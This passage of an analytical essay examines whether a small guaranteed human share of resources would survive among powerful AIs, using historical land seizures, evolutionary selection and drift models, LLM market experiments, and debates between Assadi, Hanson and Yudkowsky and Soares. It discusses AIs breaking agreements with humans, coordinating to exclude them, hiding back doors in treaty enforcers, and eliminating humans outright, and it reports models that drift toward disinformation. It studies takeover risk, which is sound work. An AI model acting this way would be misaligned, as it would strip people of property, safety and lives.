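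Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, extends the data to 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). That figure includes failed attempts, so it doesn't mean that states made 63 more seizures after 2016. The book also finds that miscalculated land grabs started many of the wars since 1945, which suggests that salami tactics are risky even for states that choose their targets carefully.

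Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that neither the material nor the ethnic value of disputed land explains most attempts to seize it since 1945. States more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and many attempts stem from the career ambitions of military officers. A tiny human share would be fairly safe from AIs that cared only about its value. We don't know whether AIs would also care about looking bold, but if they did, an undefended planet might be an attractive target.

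These figures support only part of the idea of encroachment. They show that takers prefer small gains to large ones and avoid places where someone would fight, but not that small gains add up until the victim has nothing left. Very few states have disappeared since 1945, although many have lost some land. This may be because most states, unlike the holders of a human share, become more determined to resist after the first loss and can buy weapons or find allies.

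### Landed aristocracies

Humans could also lose ground through dilution. Beren Millidge, who writes about AI, compares future humans to the landowning aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government when factories and railways needed enormous investment, so they should have been able to own the new economy too. Within one or two centuries they had a minor role at best, even in countries that had no violent revolution.

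Part of the reason is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Landlords knew what a field would yield, so they could charge a rent that took almost everything a tenant produced beyond a bare living. They did not know what a factory on the same site would earn, and they competed for tenants, so industrialists kept much of the profit. Many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested what they made, which left outsiders few chances to buy in. Humans who own shares in today's companies might similarly miss the AI businesses that grow fastest.

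Millidge calculates that if incumbents keep 99 percent of the economy in each round of growth and newcomers get the rest, the original owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents probably keep less than 50 percent per round. Even at 50 percent, ten rounds would leave the original owners with about a thousandth.

This exaggerates the speed, because owners keep their old wealth when new wealth appears. Suppose the economy doubles and newcomers get half of the new wealth. The original owners' share then falls from 100 percent to 75, rather than 50. If existing owners always get half of the new wealth, in proportion to what they already have, the original owners' share falls to about 6 percent after ten doublings (0.75¹⁰) and continues toward zero.

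Taxation, as well as competition, reduced aristocratic landholdings. Britain introduced a new estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8 percent, and governments raised that rate in steps to 80 percent by 1949. Aristocrats kept their titles and their deeds, but heirs had to sell land to pay the duty. This was a kind of encroachment, and democratic governments carried it out for reasons that many people still find persuasive.

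One objection is that many of the heirs are still rich. The Duke of Westminster owns some of the most expensive streets in London because in 1677 an ancestor married a girl who had inherited the fields there. The economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti matched surnames in Florence and found that the families paying the most tax in 2011 tended to have been near the top in 1427. Survivors like these are easy to pick out, but Millidge accepts the objection's main point, that humans could grow much richer while their share shrinks.

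However, aristocrats had advantages that humans would lack. They controlled parliaments during much of their decline, and they could run businesses as well as anyone else if they learned how. Some also rescued their estates by marrying industrialists' daughters.

### Selection, sympathy and the gap in ability

Broken promises are easier to find than kept ones because they are more famous. In 1921 the League of Nations awarded the Åland Islands to Finland, on condition that Finland protect the Swedish-speaking islanders' language, land and self-government. Finland has done so for more than a century, though the islands have only about 30,000 people today. Spain gave pensions to descendants of the Aztec emperor Moctezuma, and Mexico kept paying some of them until 1934. Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of guarantees to weak groups, so the proportion that survived is unknown. The closest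 available source is the rollback dataset, which covers land rather than people.

Some of the shares that lasted belonged to people who were useful to the guarantor. Assadi says on AXRP that the Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles because this made Mexico easier to govern. He also says the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese they had conquered and turn the country into pasture, but dropped the plan when an adviser, Yelü Chucai, pointed out that they could tax the Chinese instead. A superintelligent AI might have no comparable use for humans.

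Human motives could bias the comparison in either direction. Many Americans opposed Cherokee removal, and allotment ended partly because its results embarrassed the government responsible. Finland's leaders could easily imagine being a minority. AIs might lack such sympathy, but they might also lack Jackson's hatred of Indians and an officer's wish for promotion. More rational guarantors would behave better if Assadi is right that the worst seizures were irrational, but worse if sympathy stopped rational guarantors from going further.

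The difference in ability between humans and AIs is the hardest to allow for. Assadi considers Tasmania the closest historical match to the takeover that people fear from AI. British settlers arrived in 1803 and within about thirty years had killed or removed nearly all the Aboriginal population, who had been cut off from the mainland for some 12,000 years and had very simple technology. He thinks the outcome depended on the size of the gap between the two groups and on their lack of a shared property system. Filan replied that the gap between humans and AIs will presumably become that large eventually. Assadi expects humans and AIs to have shared a property system for a long time by then, and he thinks that would protect humans.

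The Cherokee don't fit this view well. They had a written constitution, a newspaper, farms like their neighbors' and lawyers who won in the Supreme Court, but they still lost their land. They were as intelligent as the people who took it, as were the Tasmanians. Of these cases, only the protected areas involve a gap in understanding like the one humans might face with powerful AIs, and few of those areas are more than 150 years old.

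## Whether competition favors AIs that pay nothing to humans

Competition between AIs could shrink the human share even if no AI wanted to take anything from humans. This could happen through selection, in which AIs that grow or copy themselves faster come to hold more of the total resources. An AI that pays tribute to humans has slightly less to invest than one that doesn't, so it grows slightly more slowly. Given enough time, the AIs that pay could end up with a negligible part of the economy, and the tribute would dwindle with them.

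### The argument and where it comes from

The argument needs four premises:

1. AIs differ in how much tribute they pay.
2. Paying tribute slows an AI's growth.
3. An AI's copies and successors mostly inherit its tendency to pay or not to pay.
4. Nobody stops the AIs that don't pay.

The first three are versions of the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which acts on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at different rates. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs will meet all three. Users will want AIs customized for different purposes, developers will base new AIs on old ones, and some designs will spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AIs with weak constraints to spread fastest. An AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, even if the second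 rarely breaks it. AIs could also go through many generations within minutes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined software minds competing for work. Minds that spent time on things they valued for their own sake could lose out to minds that only worked, and even consciousness might disappear if it didn't help them compete. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that something similar happened with farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land could feed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Almost everyone ended up farming, although nobody had chosen that outcome.

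In October 2025, Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon on the forum LessWrong, applied the argument to a protected Earth. He granted the optimistic assumptions that the first powerful AIs are reasonably kind, that defense is easier than attack, and that an agreement protects Earth and leaves it some sunlight. He still expected ordinary humans to die out within a few decades, unless they changed into something else or fled to deep-space habitats, which AIs would later consume.

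He reasoned that the first AIs' kindness would have to last through many generations. AIs that grab more resources have more descendants, which also grab resources, and the pressure to do so rises once no unclaimed matter is left in the solar system. AIs that cared about humans could agree on permanent safeguards, but they would have to do it early. If AIs experience hundreds or thousands of years in one calendar year, a year's delay might be too long. Arnold called this a moderately confident guess and said he was very unsure about the details.

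Maarten Boudry argued in 2026 that AIs aren't yet a Darwinian threat because they are domesticated rather than feral. This is reasonable for AIs that people select for their own purposes. It is less reassuring about the sample settlement, because by then people would no longer decide which AIs get copied.

### How much tribute slows an AI down

Suppose AIs that pay nothing reinvest all their income and grow at a rate g, while payers give up a fraction τ of their income and grow at g(1 − τ). If N is what the non-payers hold and P is what the payers hold, then after a time t

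N/P = (N₀/P₀) × exp(gt)/exp(g(1 − τ)t) = (N₀/P₀) × exp(gτt),

where N₀ and P₀ are the amounts they started with.

If g is 1 per year, non-payers' resources multiply by about 2.7 every year, far faster than any economy has ever grown. If non-payers start with a thousandth of what payers have, they will have a thousand times as much as payers when exp(gτt) reaches a million, which happens when gτt = 13.8. With a tribute of 10 percent, this takes 138 years. With a tribute as small as the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, it takes more than twice the present age of the universe.

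Growth would stop long before that. Suppose AIs start with the output of one star and end with that of 10²² stars, a generous guess at how many they could ever reach. Their resources would then grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) only about 51 times, because ln(10²²) ≈ 51. Over the whole expansion, the ratio of non-payers' resources to payers' resources would grow by a factor of exp(51τ).

| Tribute as a fraction of income | Years for non-payers to go from 1:1000 to 1000:1 | Non-payers' gain over a 10²²-fold expansion |
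|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 138 | a factor of 160 |
| 1 percent | 1,380 | a factor of 1.7 |
| One millionth, as in the sample settlement | 13.8 million | 0.005 percent |
| Earth's portion of the sunlight | 31 billion | 0.000002 percent |

Faster growth doesn't change the last column, because it only brings the end of the expansion closer. Starting from humanity's present energy use instead of a star's output changes it only a little. The 51 rises to about 81, and a 1 percent tribute then leaves payers behind by a factor of 2.2.

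The starting proportions matter more than the tribute. If payers begin with a thousand times as much as non-payers, they still have 600 times as much after an entire expansion with a 1 percent tribute. Even with a 10 percent tribute, they end up with 86 percent of everything.

This means that if Arnold is right that the change would take only a few decades, something other than the burden of tribute has to drive it. For a tribute of one millionth to reverse the odds in 50 years, the AIs' resources would have to multiply by 2.7 every two minutes, and at that rate the AIs would run out of stars within two hours.

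Paying humans might not slow an AI's growth. The formula assumes that payers would otherwise have invested the money, but an AI that already spends a tenth of its income on things it enjoys could pay humans out of that tenth and grow just as fast. Competition would then favor AIs that spend less overall, and payments to humans would be a tiny part of the AI's disadvantage.

### Expanding first and paying later

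An AI could also put off its generosity until the competition is over. Carl Shulman made this argument in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagined two neighboring civilizations that start colonizing space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also colonize at close to the maximum speed and create those happy lives afterwards.

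The physics supports this. Nothing can travel faster than light, so beyond some point extra resources hardly speed up an expansion through space. A probe that built solar collectors around another star might also eventually harvest some 10²⁵ times the energy its journey used, which would leave plenty for both further probes and happy lives.

A patient AI could treat tribute the same way, by investing what it owes humans and paying them later out of a much larger economy. Humans might end up far richer than if they had received every payment on time. But people can't wait a thousand years for sunlight, so the AI would have to leave Earth alone in the meantime. By the calculation above, it would lose about two parts in 100 million over the whole expansion by doing so.

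The deferred payment may never come. As long as rivals are still growing, the AI has the same reason to wait as it had at the start. One reader of Arnold's essay compared such an AI to billionaires, who could irrevocably give away most of their money today but mostly spend more on increasing their own power. The AI might also stop caring about humans. If there were a 5 percent chance of this each time its resources multiplied by 2.7, the chance that it still cared after 51 such multiplications would be only 7 percent (0.95⁵¹).

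Nobody could easily tell an AI that plans to pay humans at the end from one that never intends to pay, since neither would send humans anything in the meantime. A guarantor would have no missed payment to object to until then.

Shulman's argument still shows that an AI that really wants to benefit humans needn't lose the competition. But humans would do better to ask for shares in the AI now, with the dividends reinvested, than to accept a promise to pay later. This wouldn't slow the AI's growth, and humans would own their share from the start, although they would still need someone to enforce their ownership.

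### Where a small tribute could still decide the outcome

Complying with an agreement costs something no matter how small the tribute is. An AI has to work out what it owes, keep records for auditors and check that its projects won't shade Earth. Suppose this costs 5 units a year. An AI with an income of a million would lose 0.0005 percent of it, but one with an income of 100 would lose 5 percent, and at that rate non-payers could reverse the odds in under 300 years. Exempting small AIs would solve this, but large AIs could then avoid tribute by splitting into small ones.

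Earth will be a tiny part of the total resources in use only after industry has spread across the solar system. While AIs still depend on mines and power plants on Earth, leaving the planet to humans would mean giving up nearly everything they have. An agreement signed at that stage would probably have to let AIs use part of Earth until they could move out. The AIs that moved out first might fall behind the ones that stayed.

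Suppose two AIs race to a star ten light years away at nearly the speed of light, the first to arrive keeps it, and only one of them gives tribute to humans. If tribute slows that AI in proportion, a 1 percent tribute makes it more than a month late, while a tribute equal to the sunlight that reaches Earth makes it 0.14 seconds late. If chance events typically shift each arrival by a day, an AI that is a month late almost always loses, but one that is 0.14 seconds late wins 49.99995 percent of its races. Very capable AIs might eliminate most chance events, though, and then 0.14 seconds could decide the race.

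An AI could also be strongly tempted to seize the human share, even if that share is negligible to the AI economy as a whole. An AI that stops paying saves only its own contribution, but one that seizes the share gets what all the others were paying. If a thousand AIs with equal incomes each pay a millionth of their income, the total is a thousandth of one AI's income. With a million AIs, the total equals one AI's entire income. Similarly, if a billion AIs divided the Sun's output equally, the sunlight reaching Earth would equal 45 percent of what each of them had.

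Seizing the share would give the AI a one-time gain of 45 percent, which it would keep only if the others let it. This wouldn't permanently raise its growth rate, but the gain isn't far below the 66 percent that non-payers gain over the entire expansion by avoiding a 1 percent tribute.

### Traits that go with refusing to pay

Selection acts on all of an AI's traits together, including whether it pays tribute. If refusing tribute goes with another trait that makes an AI grow 1 percent faster, non-payers will spread as though the tribute were 1 percent, even if it is only a billionth. Hendrycks's point about weak constraints is an example. An AI willing to break an agreement with humans may also be willing to break other agreements or copy itself without permission. Such links between traits could equally help payers, if AIs that break agreements struggle to find trading partners.

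*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a side effect of this kind in language models. Twenty agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. A language model wrote the new agent's instructions by varying those of one of the five most profitable agents.

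In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. The average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. Agents that skipped their working made more mistakes, though nothing in this market rewarded wrong answers. By the end, the agents' instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents didn't know the market's rules and received no feedback, so none of them had thought of this as a strategy.

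The pressure in this experiment was far stronger than a small tribute would cause. At the start, a typical agent in the second market spent three times what it earned and went bankrupt after five rounds. Pilgrim and colleagues also chose a task for which researchers already knew that longer answers tend to be more accurate. We don't know whether paying humans is correlated with any trait that matters as much to an AI's growth.

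Training a model to win over an audience can also make it produce more harmful content. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of these texts, and El and Zou trained the models on the versions the majority preferred. Although they had instructed the models to stay truthful, harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm they checked.

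The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the proportion containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The trained model beat the untrained one in 57.5 percent of comparisons. The one exception was Llama, whose posts became more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches also became roughly 40 to 60 percent more likely to misrepresent the product, depending on the training method, but sold almost no better than before. El and Zou checked one of the results on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

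These models learned from an audience's choices, and neither paid anything to an outside party. Still, in both studies, people who relied on the models for correct information could have been harmed without anyone intending it. Humans who lived on tribute would be similarly vulnerable.

### After the expansion ends

The limit of 51 multiplications applies only while AIs are growing into unclaimed resources. In Pilgrim and colleagues' population, which never grew beyond 20 agents, selection worked by replacing the agents that failed. AIs that had already claimed every star they could reach might replace one another in the same way for as long as the stars lasted. If all resources changed hands about once a year, a tribute of one millionth would again take 13.8 million years to reverse the odds, but the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years.

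Assadi gives a reason to expect competition to become harsher at that point. Income per person can't grow forever if resources are fixed, and a growing population might push it back down to subsistence, where it was for most of history. Technology now changes so quickly that conditions shift before competition can weed out many wasteful habits. If technology eventually stopped improving, there would be enough time for competition to weed them out.

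Small costs matter more when margins are thin. Suppose an AI earns 100 and needs 99.9 to maintain itself. A payment to humans of 0.1 is only a thousandth of its income, but it takes everything the AI could have used to grow, and a slightly larger payment would gradually destroy it.

But this requires resources to change hands. If an AI can defend its star system against any attacker, it can pay its tribute, live on slightly less and stay there indefinitely. Assadi lists a strong advantage for defenders as one of three things that could free societies from competitive pressure. The other two are a world government and close cooperation among powerful parties. Selection after the expansion therefore seriously threatens the human share mainly if AIs can easily take resources from one another or drive one another out of business.

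### Drift

Selection that is too weak to stop AIs from paying humans is also too weak to make them resume if they stop for some other reason. Suppose each successor an AI builds has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the disposition to pay, and nothing ever restores it. After about 6,900 generations, half of all lines of descent will have stopped paying. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. Assadi compares goals that no longer serve a purpose to the feet that whales' ancestors lost.

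Luck alone can have the same effect. If a thousand AIs are equally successful and only one pays nothing, that AI's descendants have about one chance in a thousand of eventually replacing all the others. As a rough rule from population genetics, luck matters more than selection when a trait's advantage is smaller than one divided by the size of the population. If the tribute were one millionth and there were fewer than a million AIs, whether AIs kept paying would depend mostly on luck.

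Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment without payments or bankruptcies, removing two agents at random each round. After 25 rounds, only about 7 of the 20 original lines survived. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, although nothing rewarded it. With only ten runs, this rise could have been chance, or the model that rewrote the instructions may have tended to make them more thorough. A similar bias in how AIs design their successors could slowly raise or lower what they pay humans.

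AIs have better defenses against drift than animals do. Assadi points out that they could store their values with error correction and return to an earlier version if they noticed a change. An AI would have good reason to do this to protect its own goals, whatever it thought of humans. This probably makes drift avoidable for AIs that copy themselves exactly. Drift is harder to avoid when a successor has a new design, because its builder has to judge whether the successor understands words such as "human" and "income" in the same way.

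### When competition favors those who pay

Paying into a common fund can be an advantage when the fund protects those who pay. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five commercial models. Six players started with 40 units each and paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. The fund needed 120 units by the end, or 20 from each player if they split it equally. If it fell short, a catastrophe might destroy everything they had kept.

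Four of the five models paid about that much whenever there was any risk of catastrophe, whether 10 percent or 100. Four also paid when there was no risk and paying couldn't help anyone. When Huynh and colleagues removed the moral language from the prompt and told the models that only their own cash mattered, the average payment in the game without risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 20 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The models seem to have been paying largely out of habit, which might not survive a change of instructions.

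Huynh and colleagues then used the results to simulate a population in which players copied whoever earned more. With only six players, all in one group, selection favored Qwen3-235B, which tended to pay less than the others. Everyone in a group faces the same risk, so whoever pays least earns the most. But at a 90 percent risk, the models that selection favored met the group's target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for models picked at random.

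With 30 players mixing at random, selection instead favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid almost exactly its fair share, when the risk was 50 or 90 percent. A player that paid too little could still beat the others in its own group, but the group often lost its savings, and players in other groups did better. The change appeared once the population reached seven or eight players. At a risk of 10 percent, Qwen3-235B won in both populations.

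Paying tribute to humans would resemble the high-risk games only if AIs expected to suffer terribly when humans went unpaid. Otherwise it would resemble the games with little or no risk, where selection favored paying less or paying wasted money.

Other experiments suggest that competition and cooperation can coexist. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports that groups of only altruistic agents did best in a harsh environment, while mixed groups did better in a rich one. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites work by Tonini and Galke in which competition between groups helped keep language models cooperative. It also cites a study by Ma and colleagues in which the threat of elimination made models more combative in debates and worse at the task. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users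 copied which AI assistant their more successful peers chose and how they directed it. The population kept fluctuating and never settled on a single approach, so a minority of AIs that pay humans might last a long time even if paying put them at a slight disadvantage.

In these experiments, members of the same group cooperated with each other, and all of them could benefit. Humans living under the sample settlement would have little to offer the AIs that paid them. A group of AIs that cooperated with one another and also paid humans would be at a slight disadvantage against a group that cooperated just as well and kept the money.

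## Whether taking from humans would endanger the AIs' own property

AIs that rob humans can gain an advantage over AIs that don't rob them only if the robbers still trust one another afterwards. According to the precedent argument, they wouldn't, because an AI that saw others seize human property would learn that owners can lose everything once they are weak, and it might be weak itself one day.

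### Retirees, Alaskans and AIs

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson thought law mattered more than whether future robots had the right values, which most of two dozen experts at a workshop shortly before had agreed was essential. He compared humans who can no longer compete with robots to people choosing a country to retire to, who look for low prices, good company and protection from thieves, and have little reason to check what the inhabitants believe. Such humans could live well for a long time, he argued, if the law that kept the peace among robots also kept the peace between robots and humans.

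In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a later response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson explained why robots might keep such a law. Workers save for old age and then depend on younger people, who could refuse to hand anything over but in rich countries usually don't. He argued that if courts enforced retirement and bequest contracts consistently, later generations would hesitate to break them "for fear that violations would lead to further unraveling of contract practice". He also repeated his advice to play down the distinction between humans and robots, and to settle disputes between the two groups through the same institutions each uses internally.

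Guive Assadi extends the argument to property in general. Alaskans own about $1 trillion in property, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment and would easily win a war against them. This doesn't happen partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next. Seizing the property would bring each American outside Alaska about $3,000. American households own roughly $170 trillion, so if fear of further seizures cut the value of everything else by 0.6 percent, the other states would end up poorer.

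On this view, humans could keep their property without being liked, strong or useful. The argument holds only if AIs depend on a property system they share with humans, see a taking from humans as a threat to themselves, expect that they may be weak one day, and can't simply agree to leave humans out. The loss of confidence after a taking must also harm the AIs more than they would gain from the human share.

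### A different argument, from trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to own property and make contracts, but they expect peace to come from trade. They model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. Each gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each player does better by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1,000.

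Contracts can give an AI a reason not to attack humans, because both sides gain from every exchange and the gains continue only while both survive. Suppose an attack would bring an AI a one-time gain of 2,000, while trade with humans would bring it 100 a year. Ignoring interest, peace is worth more after 20 years, but it never is if humans have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky doubts that comparative advantage would save humans, but Salib and Goldstein think it could leave them with something to sell for longer than many people expect.

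They are much more sceptical of rights that only transfer something from one side to the other. Suppose humans promise not to delete AIs or change their goals, but still make them work mostly for humans. AIs would accept this only if the promise left them with more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting. Humans would prefer it to leaving AIs alone only if they kept more than 3,000 for themselves. With 5,000 to divide, both sides can be satisfied. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead, no division satisfies both. AIs would also doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

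Tribute is the same kind of promise with the roles reversed. It costs far less in proportion, but the AIs get nothing back for it, and humans who can't fight can't punish them for stopping. So Salib and Goldstein's argument holds only as long as AIs want to trade with humans. Assadi's argument could still hold after that trade ends. He says on AXRP that humans could be pure rentiers, people who live off what they own, and AIs would still not want to damage capital markets by robbing them.

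### Whether AIs need a property system that includes humans

Assadi's main evidence that complex economies need secure property is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned food and took steps towards abolishing money. On AXRP he says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. A world war and a civil war caused some of this. Still, Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years, and later communist states accepted at least some private property.

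Daniel Filan objects that property rights are valuable because they give people who do useful things a reason to keep doing them. The Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, whereas humans in a fully automated economy would produce nothing, so robbing them wouldn't reduce output unless it frightened someone who did work.

A closer comparison is Japan's land reform of the late 1940s. Under American occupation, the government forced landlords to sell most of the farmland they rented out, for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. The landlords were rentiers, as humans would be. Japan's economy then grew faster than almost any had before, and owners of other kinds of property went on investing. This is only one case, and the occupation may have reassured people that no similar taking would follow. But the reform suggests that an economy can survive a large taking from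 people who only collect rent, if everyone else can see where the taking will stop.

Assadi's other reply is that AIs will start out in the human property system rather than design their own from scratch. They will be better than humans at some tasks and worse at others for a long time, so they will work inside human firms and accumulate assets under human law. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related argument that humans will start out owning the computers, the factories and the money, so an AI that left to build its own civilization in the desert would fall behind AIs that leased car plants from humans.

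That is a good reason for early AIs to accept human law, but it doesn't show that later ones would keep the parts that benefit only humans. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require people to obey the mice, who vote by running over a board with the options written on it. They argue that it's easy to predict the mice won't stay in charge, even though nobody could predict the day of the revolution or the government that would follow.

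This seems right about mice that own most of a city and govern it, but it is much less convincing about mice that own one small park. People under the sample settlement would govern no AIs and receive less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The story is therefore a strong objection to plans in which humans keep most of the world's wealth, but a weak one to plans in which they keep very little.

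### Whether other AIs would feel threatened

Yudkowsky and Soares's more damaging example is a farmer who takes eggs from a hen. Nobody who saw this would think the farmer was a thief and refuse to do business with him. In the same way, they argue, an AI could rob humans but be honest with other AIs, and the other AIs would know that it was honest with them.

Assadi thinks animals are a poor comparison for humans because they can't understand an offer. If ants could follow instructions and understand wages, people would hire them to clean the insides of pipes. He prefers to compare humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software. Amazon doesn't take his ice cream, because both developed within the same property system. But the ice cream seller is also protected by a government that is stronger than Amazon and answers partly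 to people like him, while humans would have only the AIs to protect them.

On AXRP, Filan applied the argument to pigs. A pig can't understand a contract, but it seems to understand not wanting to die. Filan argued that if treating the weak badly set a dangerous precedent, people who expect to live among superhuman AIs should stop eating pigs. Assadi answered that animals don't respect one another's lives either, and that most people have never considered what AIs might learn from their example, but he added that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian. Filan had the impression that people who work on AI risk are more likely than the public to be vegetarian, but that most aren't.

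So most people who know the argument don't act on it, at least where animals are concerned. They might if it were easier. Giving up meat is a daily sacrifice for many people, whereas an AI would give up a millionth of its income or less.

The egg example works because hens have never owned anything. If hens had long held legal title to land, other landowners might well be alarmed to see a farmer void it. An AI would therefore have most reason to worry about a taking that broke a rule that also protected its own property. Taking ordinary land or company shares that humans held on the same terms as AIs would break such a rule.

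The argument that taking from humans would endanger the AIs' own property doesn't apply well to the sample settlement, which gives humans a special share under a special agreement. AIs could cancel a payment that only humans receive without casting doubt on any AI's title. Hanson's advice to play down the distinction between humans and robots therefore counts against reserving a share for humans as such. But if humans held ordinary property instead, nothing would exempt it from taxes that only AIs can afford.

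### Whether every AI expects to be weak one day

Assadi asked listeners to imagine three ranks of AI above humans, called A, B and C, with C the most capable. If the C AIs propose to rob humans, the A AIs will see that they are the next weakest. Filan replied that the robbing could obviously stop at humans, because the A AIs still work and humans don't. Assadi answered that the A AIs will one day be useless too and will then have only their savings, so a rule that those who don't work don't eat would eventually hurt them as well.

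This argument is stronger because the human share is small. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of becoming obsolete, and that sparing humans now would raise its chance of keeping its property once obsolete by one in 10,000. Sparing them is then worth one part in 20,000 of its property. If joining in the robbery would increase its property by only one part in a million, sparing humans is worth 50 times as much.

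But even one in 10,000 may be too high. The C AIs will decide what to do with the A AIs based on what they stand to gain at the time. The earlier treatment of humans affects that decision only if everyone takes past conduct as a guide to what others will tolerate.

There may also be a final rank of AIs, if designs eventually stop improving. These AIs would never become obsolete, so they would have nothing to fear from a bad precedent. The rank below will know that the last AIs have no such reason to spare it, so it won't gain any safety by sparing others, and the same reasoning applies down to the AIs just above humans. The defender in the salami example reasoned backward in the same way, from the last slice to the first, and lost its reason to resist. But no rank could be sure that it was the last, which would weaken this reasoning. Assadi also suggests that tastes and forms of business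 might keep changing after engineering has reached its limits, so even the best-designed AI could go out of fashion.

Assadi's fallback argument, if some AIs are safe from expropriation forever, was that weaker AIs could strike. If the safe AIs made up 60 percent of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40 percent, the weaker ones might respond to seeing humans robbed by demanding higher wages, or by threatening to destroy the computers they run on if anyone attacked them. Filan pointed out that the stronger AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same hardware, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi replied that an economy will probably always want small, cheap models for simple jobs, so the stronger AIs would only have to build them again.

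This is a fair reason to expect AIs to protect other AIs that work. It extends to humans, who don't work, only if the weaker AIs would strike when humans were robbed, and they would do that only if they already saw the robbery as a threat to themselves.

### Whether AIs could agree to leave humans out

If AIs could make perfectly reliable agreements, they could rob humans and promise one another to stop there. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect one another's minds for dishonest intentions, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. They might also supervise the construction of a new AI that both sides trusted to represent them. Humans couldn't take part in such deals, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one built to cheat them.

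Assadi doubts that any of this would work perfectly. According to bargaining theory, even rational parties can fail to agree, because one side may know things it can't safely reveal and both may be unable to bind their future selves. Showing another AI one's code would help less than it sounds, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. One party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, and a less capable party might be unable to find it. He expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but thinks precedents will matter as long as AIs predict one another's behavior partly from the past.

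Assadi is probably right that AIs won't coordinate perfectly, but they could exclude humans with far less coordination. A rule that AIs can own things and humans can't is short and easy to check without knowing what other AIs are thinking, and each AI has reason to follow it if it expects the others to.

His answer is that the world could divide in many other ways, such as into rival coalitions that each include humans and AIs. He thinks "AIs against humans" becomes an obvious division mainly if humans enslave AIs, and mentions Haiti, whose first ruler after independence ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. This is a good reason to treat AIs decently. But decent treatment wouldn't make humans any easier to copy or inspect, and those differences would remain obvious even to AIs that never had a grievance.

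### Three powers that protect one another, and a fourth

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, shows when rivals have reason to protect one another without any law. In its model, each player has a fixed amount of power. A coalition can eliminate everyone outside it if it holds more than a set fraction of total power, here one half. Eliminated players get nothing and never return. A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no smaller coalition within it both holds more than half of its power and is itself self-enforcing. A coalition of one is always self-enforcing.

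Suppose three AIs have 3, 4 and 5 units of power. The AIs with 3 and 4 together hold 7 of the 12 units, a majority, so they could eliminate the AI with 5. But the AI with 4 would then hold more than half of the remaining 7 units and could eliminate its partner. The AI with 3 foresees this and refuses. The other two pairs fail for the same reason, because the AI with 5 would hold a majority in either pair and could eliminate its partner. No AI can act alone either, since none holds more than 6 units. All three are therefore safe, even if they dislike one another.

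If humans are added with a power of 0.01, the three AIs hold 12 of the 12.01 units, far more than half, and are already known to be self-enforcing. They can therefore eliminate humans and be exactly as safe as before.

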